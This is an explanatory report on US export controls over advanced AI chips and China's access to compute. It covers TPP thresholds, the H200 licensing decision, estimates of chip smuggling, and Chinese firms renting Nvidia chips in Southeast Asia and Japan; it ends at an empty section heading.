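# Restricting sanctioned states' access to computing power for training frontier AI

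## Chips, clusters and rented computing power

Training the most capable AI models takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, and nearly all of it comes from specialized chips that a handful of mostly American companies design. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the best of these chips to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. But a Chinese AI developer can rent chips in a Malaysian or Japanese data center and run them from Beijing over the internet. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies in the mid-2020s could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them elsewhere. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule to restrict such rentals.

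A state that wants to limit a rival's compute therefore has to consider remote access, which means using chips over a network without owning or holding them. Providers supply rented compute as a service, hour by hour, whereas a chip crosses a border once. Most of what makes rented compute harder or easier to control follows from this difference.

### What a training run uses

An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which a training run sets. The model makes predictions on a batch of data, then software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats a great many times. Nearly all of the computation involves multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), which AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 do very fast.

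Training a large model on one chip would take centuries, so developers divide the work among thousands. The chips have to exchange results at every step, because each needs the updated parameters before it can continue, and a chip sits idle while it waits for data. The fast links that join the chips into a cluster therefore matter almost as much as the chips themselves. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* that, with the technology of the time, training large systems required chips in the same physical place. This requirement is somewhat flexible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, mentions spreading a training run across several clusters as one way for developers to keep scaling up.

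Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, puts less load on the links between chips. Each request needs only one chip or a small group of them, and requests are independent, so an operator can spread them over many sites. A popular model may still need as many chips for inference as it needed for training. Training itself now includes inference, because developers train models partly by having them attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts.

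### Counting operations

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, and anyone who knows the hardware can estimate it:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips wait for memory and for each other.

Take 1,000 H100s. Each has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If they run at half of that for 370 hours, a little over 15 days, the total is

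1,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 × (370 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ operations.

This is close to an example from the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports it as a language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 H100-hours and 6.5 × 10²³ operations. (The utilization of one half is what those two figures imply.)

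The largest known training run in Epoch AI's key figures, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The same 1,000 chips at the same utilization would need roughly 32 years to do that, and 100,000 chips would need just under four months. A developer with too few chips can partly compensate by training for longer, and longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a developer whose run takes a year will finish with a model trained on far less compute than the newest ones.

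### Total processing performance

US export rules do not count the operations in a training run. They rate the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

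TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the chip's data sheet. For one H100, that speed is 989 trillion operations per second, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives about 15,800.

The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Multiplying by it roughly cancels that gain. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's modes give different results, the highest one counts. The calculation must use the chip's speed on ordinary "dense" matrices. Nvidia also advertises a speed about twice as high for matrices in which the chip can skip many zeros, and using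 that speed in the formula gives about double the legal value.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. For 1,000 H100s it is 15.8 million, which is above the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule on remote access begins to apply. TPP measures theoretical speed and does not account for utilization, memory, how long the chips run or the links between them. As a result, 1,000 H100s scattered over a hundred offices have the same aggregate TPP as 1,000 in one cluster, although only the cluster is much use for a large training run.

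Analysts often compare the computing power of companies or countries in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would supply the same compute.

### From the chip designer to the user

An AI chip passes through many companies before anyone trains a model on it. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates it, and a packaging company joins it to its memory. A server maker builds it into a machine, typically with seven others. The machine goes to a data center, whose owner supplies the building, power and cooling, and may also own the servers or only lease out the floor space. A cloud provider rents the machines to customers. Some customers are end users, who run software on the machines, and others are resellers, which rent capacity in bulk and rent it out again.

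Until it reaches the data center, computing hardware is sold as physical goods with serial numbers and customs papers. Customers then rent its computing power through a contract and a login. Google designs chips, owns data centers, rents out capacity and trains its own models. These roles can also be split among half a dozen companies, each in a different country, and the chip designer may then have no dealings with the eventual user.

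Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the five largest US data center companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That estimate omits smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it is a poor guide to how much compute they can use. Companies can build frontier models on rented compute, and in the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from cloud providers.

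What a customer can do with compute depends on what exactly the supplier hands over.

| Arrangement | What the customer controls | What the supplier can normally see | Can the customer train a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning chips | The machines and everything on them | Little or nothing after delivery | Yes, with enough chips |
| Renting machines (infrastructure as a service, IaaS) | All the software and data | Who pays, how much, and basic technical data on use of the hardware | Yes, with enough chips |
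| Renting a managed platform | Its own data and code, within the provider's tools | The same, plus whatever passes through those tools | Sometimes, if the platform is flexible enough |
| Calling a finished model | Only its requests | The requests and the answers | No |

Heim and colleagues similarly count infrastructure as a service (IaaS) as providing compute, along with platforms that give flexible enough access to the hardware, but they exclude services that offer only a ready-made model.

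Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the arrangement that matters most for sanctioned states, because the customer keeps the model it trains. After training, the customer can copy the parameters home and run the model on other chips. If the provider then cancels the contract, the customer loses the computing power to train its next model but keeps the one it has. A customer that only queries a finished model never receives its parameters, although it can train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation.

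### The chip, machine time and the model

A government or a company can cut off a sanctioned state's access to computing power at three points, each controlled by different people.

The exporting government controls access to chips before delivery by granting or refusing a license, and the seller has to comply. Once a chip is in a Chinese data center, the government has no ordinary way to turn it off, and the buyer can use it for as long as it lasts.

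A data center operator or cloud provider controls the computing power it rents out. The customer depends on the provider every day, so the provider can stop a training run halfway through. It can also refuse one customer, or one kind of work, while serving everyone else, which is why Heim and colleagues regard compute providers as a more precise and adaptable instrument than export controls on chips. But a provider can refuse only customers it recognizes, and a company that expects a refusal has a strong incentive to rent through a subsidiary or reseller. A government also has to work through the provider, which may be a foreign company under foreign law.

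A developer that hosts its own model can cut off users by closing their accounts, but only while it keeps the model's parameters to itself. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download. The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license to export certain models' parameters, but the government never enforced the rule. The November 2026 rule removed the requirement, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. American companies now largely decide whether Chinese users can access their models.

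### Export controls, lists and sanctions

BIS works through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The EAR cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), they apply to everything in the United States, to US-origin items anywhere, to foreign-made items with enough US content, and to some foreign-made products of US technology. BIS can therefore restrict what a Malaysian company does with a chip made in Taiwan. A license requirement may depend on the item and its destination, on who will receive it, or on what the recipient will do with it. BIS calls the last kind an end-use control.

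The EAR regulate the movement of items, so they have never fitted computing services well. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that a company supplying computing capacity is not the exporter of what its customers make with it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning: the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." When a Chinese company rents an H100 in Malaysia, it sends its data to the chip, which stays in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule restricts the service indirectly, through an end-use control on chips bound for data centers that supply large amounts of compute to certain foreign companies.

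Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, determines which companies are covered. The list has 22 countries. The State Department identifies them through public notices, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are the ones that matter for AI, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Haiti, Cambodia and Nicaragua. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, and the chip rules add Macau. A company is covered if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, is in any of these places. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore covered, even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore.

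The Entity List is narrower and names particular foreign organizations. Exporters need a license to send them items subject to the EAR, whatever country they are in. Because the list works by name, it may not cover a listed organization's new subsidiary. BIS tried to fix this in September 2025 with a rule that extended each listing to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later, after trade negotiations with China, BIS suspended the rule, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) recounts.

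Sanctions are a separate body of law, administered mostly by the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control. A financial sanction freezes the assets of a named person or company and generally forbids Americans from doing any business with them. It also applies to companies that are at least half owned by sanctioned persons. A service sanction forbids supplying a type of service, such as cloud computing, to a country or its government.

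Export controls apply based on the item, whereas sanctions apply based on who is party to the deal. A US export control can cover a Malaysian cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips even if no American is involved, but only if the chips are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A sanction on services requires an American cloud company to turn away a sanctioned customer whatever chips the company uses. A Malaysian competitor can still take the business, unless Malaysia adopts the same ban or Washington threatens to punish foreign companies that ignore it.

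## US export controls on AI chips and the smuggling they face

### When a chip needs a license

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover advanced AI chips made abroad with US technology, even if the chips never enter the United States. For example, they cover a rack of Nvidia chips that a server maker in Taiwan ships to a customer in Malaysia. This coverage, called a foreign direct product rule, applies worldwide for these chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

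The server maker then looks up the chip's classification. BIS lists advanced AI chips under code 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Since October 2023, the main test has been total processing performance (TPP). Data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the H100 at about 15,800, fall in the most tightly controlled part of the category. So do some weaker chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

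The license requirement for a controlled chip depends on where the chip is going and who will get it. As of December 2026, exporters need a license for any country under a US arms embargo, for Macau, and for a further group of countries, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia. The November 2026 rule on remote access added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters also need a license if the buyer's headquarters makes it a covered company, even when the data center is in Frankfurt.

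A license requirement still allows any export that BIS approves. Under a "presumption of denial", the agency refuses unless the applicant has an unusually good case, while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each application on its merits. Much of the argument over US chip policy in 2026 was about which standard should apply to the H200 chip.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

BIS published the first chip controls in October 2022. Its *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* describes the aim as limiting China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage." The original version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it was powerful and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). The link test made some sense, because slow links hold back a training cluster. But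 Nvidia could stay below the threshold by slowing only the links. It sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800, which performed about as many operations per second as the A100 and H100.

BIS restricted those two chips in October 2023 by dropping the link test and tightening the limits on processing performance. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed (a TPP of roughly 2,400). ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* how much Nvidia hardware China bought lawfully at each stage, drawing on Epoch AI's data.

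| Nvidia chip | When China could buy it | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

With some AMD chips added, the total is a little over 460,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2% of the roughly 20 million worldwide. This figure understates the H20's value for inference, which depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. The H20 has very fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. A limit on total processing performance (TPP) therefore restricts training more than inference.

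The October 2023 revision also added a headquarters test, which required a license for chips bound for third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. A Chinese company could therefore no longer buy H100s for its own building in Singapore without a license. The text did not mention rentals, though BIS argued in 2026 that it had always covered them.

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20 as well. It lifted the restriction in July, but by then the Chinese government had its own reservations and restricted H20 imports.

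### The H200 decision

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. This was a much larger concession than allowing H20 sales, because the H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more and faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January, moving the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still faced a presumption of denial.

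To qualify for the easier review, applicants had to show that the sales would not reduce the production capacity available to US customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). They also had to identify their customers' remote end users in certain countries (Mondaq, *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The total volume sold to China could not exceed half the volume sold to US customers. Because the chips came to the United States for testing, the government could also collect a 25% tariff before they went on to China. Chinese officials reportedly worried that chips sent through the United States might arrive with hidden vulnerabilities.

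Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the prospective buyers, gave edits and feedback on the draft conditions through Nvidia, according to a congressional committee's findings reported in The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance’s unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees BIS, published the licensing data in November 2026. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. BIS approved all 150,000 chips requested for Tencent. For Alibaba, it approved 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 requested, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

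Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reports that in May, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy them, but Nvidia had delivered none because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. ByteDance and Tencent received roughly 10,000 each over the summer, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). Nvidia booked $2.4 billion in H200 sales to China in the three months ending in October, then stopped all shipments, including licensed ones.

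For most of 2026, Beijing did more than BIS to keep H200s out of China. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered everything BIS approved, Chinese companies would have gained nearly twice as much computing power as they had ever lawfully bought from foreign chipmakers.

### Applications for data centers in Southeast Asia

The policy was stricter toward Chinese companies building abroad. The case-by-case standard applied only to exports from the United States to China and Macau, not to reexports or transfers (Goldstein, Sandberg-Zakian and colleagues, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said that if a large Chinese technology company wanted a data center in Malaysia, "you cannot buy H200s to do that" (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026).

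ByteDance and Alibaba applied anyway, seeking 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the House disclosure, which ChinaTalk reported on in November 2026. The disclosure also showed that BIS had returned every application without action, meaning it neither approved nor formally denied them, so the companies did not get the chips.

The quantity was roughly equal to the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies were renting abroad at the time. ByteDance could apparently still rent H200s from a Malaysian company, even though it could not get a license to own them in Malaysia.

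### The position in December 2026

| Shipment of advanced AI chips | Treatment |
|---|---|
| H200 or weaker, from the United States to China | License, case-by-case review with conditions. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s. |
| Blackwell or newer, to China | License, presumption of denial |
| To a Chinese company's own data center in a third country | License. BIS returned ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications. |
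| To a non-US company in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | License, since November 19, 2026 |
| To a US company's data center in those five countries | No destination-based license, but the exporter must report the shipment |
| To the United Arab Emirates | License, except for transactions involving only certain preapproved parties |
| To a non-Chinese company in Japan or Germany | No destination-based license |

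The November 2026 end-use control on data centers that serve covered companies applies on top of these requirements.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

These rules govern companies that apply for licenses. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), the best public estimate of the illegal trade, puts the compute smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China and about 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute. The estimate covers only chips that entered the country, so it excludes chips rented abroad.

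Each smuggled chip has to be diverted from the lawful supply chain and then resold to a user in China, so Epoch AI built two models, one that starts from diversion and one that starts from resale.

Epoch AI's researchers compiled public allegations of chip diversion from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They range from a college student with six A100s to a $2.5 billion scheme in which, according to US prosecutors, employees of the server maker Supermicro sent machines to a front company that passed them on to China. That scheme accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Another 111,000 are chips apparently missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Nearly nine-tenths of this total comes from these two cases, neither of which prosecutors had proved in court when Epoch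 AI published.

The model discounts the allegations because some may be false and some chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, although other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. The model then divides by a detection rate, the share of smuggling that journalists or prosecutors have found. Epoch AI's middle value is about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, although one of the study's notes gives 60% as the upper bound.

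The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators are assumed to have found. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents remain after the discounts. The total is then 1.5 million if investigators found 10% of all smuggling, 600,000 if they found 25%, and under 190,000 if they found 80%. Epoch AI has no direct evidence for this rate. It based its assumption partly on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where the figure is about 33%. It argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This is plausible but does not narrow the range much.

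The resale model starts with vendors inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and vendors advertise. *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips, one of which described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI multiplies a range of vendor counts (38 to 150 for 2024, 20 to 200 for 2025) by a range of yearly sales per vendor (about 200 to 12,000 chips). It raises the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the H20 was off the market and the *Financial Times* reported that one seller had sold almost $400 million in chips. Finally, it scales up the total, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors.

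| Estimate, cumulative through 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, diversion model | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale model | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The combined estimate averages random draws from the two models, with more weight on diversion. Averaging narrows the range and, because both distributions have long upper tails, raises the median. The narrower range may not be fully justified, because five of the cases supply evidence to both models, and the Supermicro servers may be some of the same ones that the *Financial Times* saw on sale in China. The agreement with ChinaTalk is also weaker support than it seems, because both estimates build on earlier work by Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American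 Security, a Washington think tank, who put the 2024 figure at 140,000 chips with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

Some of the smuggling allegations could prove false, so the known cases are not strictly a minimum, though they are often treated as one. But they include only smuggling that somebody noticed and made public, and competent smugglers leave little evidence. Epoch AI thinks it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, which seems right, but how far above is uncertain by a factor of about five.

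### What physical control does well and where it leaks

A great advantage of hardware controls is that so few companies make the chips. BIS only needs Nvidia, AMD and a handful of manufacturers to comply, and they mostly do. Each time BIS changed the limits, Nvidia redesigned its chips to meet them. Nvidia was plainly working around the purpose of the rules, but it also sold China much weaker hardware than it otherwise would have.

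Counting chips can also reveal possible smuggling. The suspicion about Megaspeed arose because it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could catalog only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Smuggled chips can also cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price on China's black market, and buyers get no support from Nvidia. ChinaTalk questions how much of the smuggled stock is usable in large clusters without that support, though engineers outside Nvidia may be able to fix the hardware.

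Smuggling begins when the first buyer passes the chips on. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the listed customer could not have stored or used most of the servers it ordered, and brokers moved them on to others. Tighter rules make smuggling more profitable. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion in AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the H20 was off limits.

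Even for licensed sales, export controls depend on knowing who the customer is. Many of Nvidia's H200 applications named outside companies that might install the systems, including Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies. According to Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*, reporters who visited the two companies' offices found them empty, and nobody there had heard of either company. BIS had approved sales involving both. Every application in the disclosure stated that the risk of diversion was low, so BIS could not use that statement to identify the riskier ones.

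Inspections do not always prevent diversion. One broker in Epoch AI's list, who calls himself William, arranged an order of 2,400 chips, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check the installation. Epoch AI still counts the chips as diverted. A visit or a license records where a machine was supposed to be on a certain date, but the machine can be moved afterwards. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) described Chinese financing records that listed a rack of Blackwell chips, apparently at a Shanghai facility, as security for a $14 million loan. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said it had shipped racks to Malaysia under license. The report does not establish how the equipment got to Shanghai, if it did.

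Enforcement is also slow. BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before prosecutors made the allegations public. Investigators can still trace a server years later, but the buyer has used it in the meantime.

### What China can make for itself

Even perfectly enforced export controls would leave China with its own chips. ChinaTalk estimated in 2026 that Chinese companies had supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents (range 560,000 to 1.1 million), with Huawei accounting for more than three-quarters of the total. By this estimate, Chinese-designed chips had given China about twice as much computing power as legal imports had.

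Some of the chips counted as China's domestic supply may have been made abroad, however. A shell company obtained nearly three million chips for Huawei from foreign production, according to a December 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025). The committee argued that this supply accounted for the volume of Huawei's flagship chip, the Ascend 910C, and that its planned successor was a step backward because a Chinese factory would have to make it. The committee's chairman was campaigning against H200 sales at the time, which gave him a strong incentive to play down Huawei's prospects. Still, if the account is right, a good part of China's supposedly domestic compute came from getting around the export controls.

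BIS has tried to close that leak in two ways. In December 2024, it extended its controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). In January 2025, it tightened the checks that foundries must make on whose designs they are producing. These measures probably do more to limit China's total compute than any decision about the H20 did, because China would have little need to import or smuggle good chips if it could make them in quantity.

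Beijing has encouraged Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and its reluctance to let in H200s fits that policy. Domestic chips are a poorer substitute than one would expect from the totals. It is unclear whether Huawei's hardware reaches its advertised speeds, and ChinaTalk finds that domestic chips are in much smaller clusters than the ones Chinese companies rent abroad.

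## How Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad

Chinese companies that want thousands of Nvidia's newest chips in one place have mostly had to rent them abroad. Neither side usually announces these rentals. Journalists have reported several since 2025, but in most cases only anonymous sources have named the customer.

| Tenant | Owner of the chips | Place | Chips | Basis for naming the tenant |
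|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese AI developer, never named | Not known | Malaysia | About 300 servers | None |
| INF Tech | Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | Newspaper investigation |
| Tencent | Datasection | Near Osaka, Japan | A large part of 15,000 Blackwells | Anonymous sources |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Various non-Chinese companies | Singapore and Malaysia | Not known | Two anonymous sources |
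| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | About 36,000 Blackwells, planned | Anonymous sources, partly backed by company statements |
| Tencent | Oracle | Several sites in Southeast Asia | About 100,000 of unknown type, canceled | Anonymous sources |

### Two small rentals in Malaysia and Indonesia

In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives contained 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, or about 2,400 chips if each server had the usual eight. Raffaele Huang and Liza Lin reported the trip in the *Wall Street Journal* that June, citing people involved in the planning.

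The engineers flew because sending the data over the internet could have taken months (at 100 megabits per second, 80 terabytes takes about 74 days). They had already spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, since big changes would be hard to make once the data had left China. They went home with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's parameters.

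The developer had first used this data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, Nvidia and its vendors began checking more strictly who was using the chips, and the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. Both thought a Malaysian name might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The reporters found the company in a corporate registry document.

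In November 2025 the *Journal* traced a rental of similar size in Indonesia and named the companies involved. Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, bought Blackwell chips from Nvidia and sold 32 racks of them for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, according to PC Gamer's summary. Indosat ordered them after securing a tenant, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that Tom's Hardware describes as developing AI for finance and health. The chips stayed in Indonesia, although some outlets reported that they went to China.

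Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. That stake is too small to trigger even the half-ownership rule that BIS adopted and then suspended in 2025.

Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, considers 2,300 chips enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. This somewhat understates INF Tech's computing power. A Blackwell chip does roughly two and a half times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so 2,300 of them running at half of peak speed would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days. That is a twentieth of the training run for Grok 4, too little to train a model at the 2025 frontier but enough to train a substantial one from scratch.

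### Tencent's chips in Japan

Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, reportedly rents chips from Datasection, a small Tokyo cloud provider. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Datasection had more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for "a significant portion" of its 15,000 Blackwell chips. In the passage Wccftech quotes, people familiar with the matter say the customer is Tencent and that it deals with Datasection through a third party. Tan and others later described the deal as covering all 15,000 chips, which is more than the original report supports.

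*Barron's* also named Tencent, citing one person. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, answered, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable.

Datasection's own accounts support much of the story. According to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*, they list NauNau Japan, a Tokyo business partner, as the source of 30.5 billion yen in the year to March 2026, essentially all of Datasection's revenue from AI infrastructure. Datasection describes the customer behind NauNau as one of the world's largest cloud providers but cites confidentiality for not naming it. Only anonymous sources have identified the customer as Tencent.

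### Where Alibaba and ByteDance train their models

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train some of their best models in Southeast Asia, according to a *Financial Times* report of November 2025. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025) attributes the claim to two people with direct knowledge. The companies train in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, and the models include Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, according to TechSpot. Training abroad had increased steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, could still train at home because it had stocked up on Nvidia chips before the bans.

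Summaries of the report differ on which chips the companies used. TechSpot mentions chips related to the A100 and H100, while Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) says they used H20s. TechSpot's version is much more plausible, because Nvidia designed the H20 for customers in China who could buy nothing better, and a company renting chips in Malaysia had no reason to settle for it.

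The Chinese government also gave ByteDance a reason to go abroad. In the same week, The Information cited ByteDance employees as saying that Chinese regulators had barred the company from using Nvidia chips in new data centers in China.

The two sources did not identify specific data centers or their owners, but later reporting named some. ByteDance is the biggest customer of DayOne, which has data centers in Malaysia, and also uses Bridge Data Centres' Malaysian sites, according to *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. Alibaba is a customer of a Malaysian data center owned by Digital Halo. Oracle, which has several data centers in Malaysia, is one of ByteDance's main suppliers in Asia, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026). These reports do not show which models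 were trained at which sites, or on how many chips.

### Aolani's project for ByteDance

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, to install about 500 racks of Blackwell chips in Malaysia, or about 36,000 chips at 72 per rack. Aolani would buy the racks from Aivres, the same server maker as in the Indonesian deal, and the hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance wanted the cluster for research outside China and for customers around the world, according to Reuters' account of the article.

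Aolani would formally own and operate the whole cluster. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia said the arrangement was lawful provided the cluster complied with export controls. The cluster's 36,000 chips would have about as much computing power as 90,000 H100s, enough to perform as much computation as Grok 4's training run in a little over four months.

But the 36,000 chips were only planned. Aolani told the *Journal* it was operating about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, or 4% of the cluster's projected cost. By November it was inviting banks to join a $480 million loan for more chips, which would have paid for roughly a fifth of the cluster at the *Journal*'s price.

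Then, on November 16, the US government announced its rule on remote access. Bankers at five lenders discussed withdrawing from the loan or declining to join it, and some called it dead, according to unnamed people cited in *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Aolani said it was working with regulators and its financing partners to deliver the project in full compliance.

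The supply of chips was also in doubt. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported that the server makers Dell and Supermicro had told customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia that shipments had stopped. It added that ByteDance might leave the project.

### Oracle's canceled lease to Tencent

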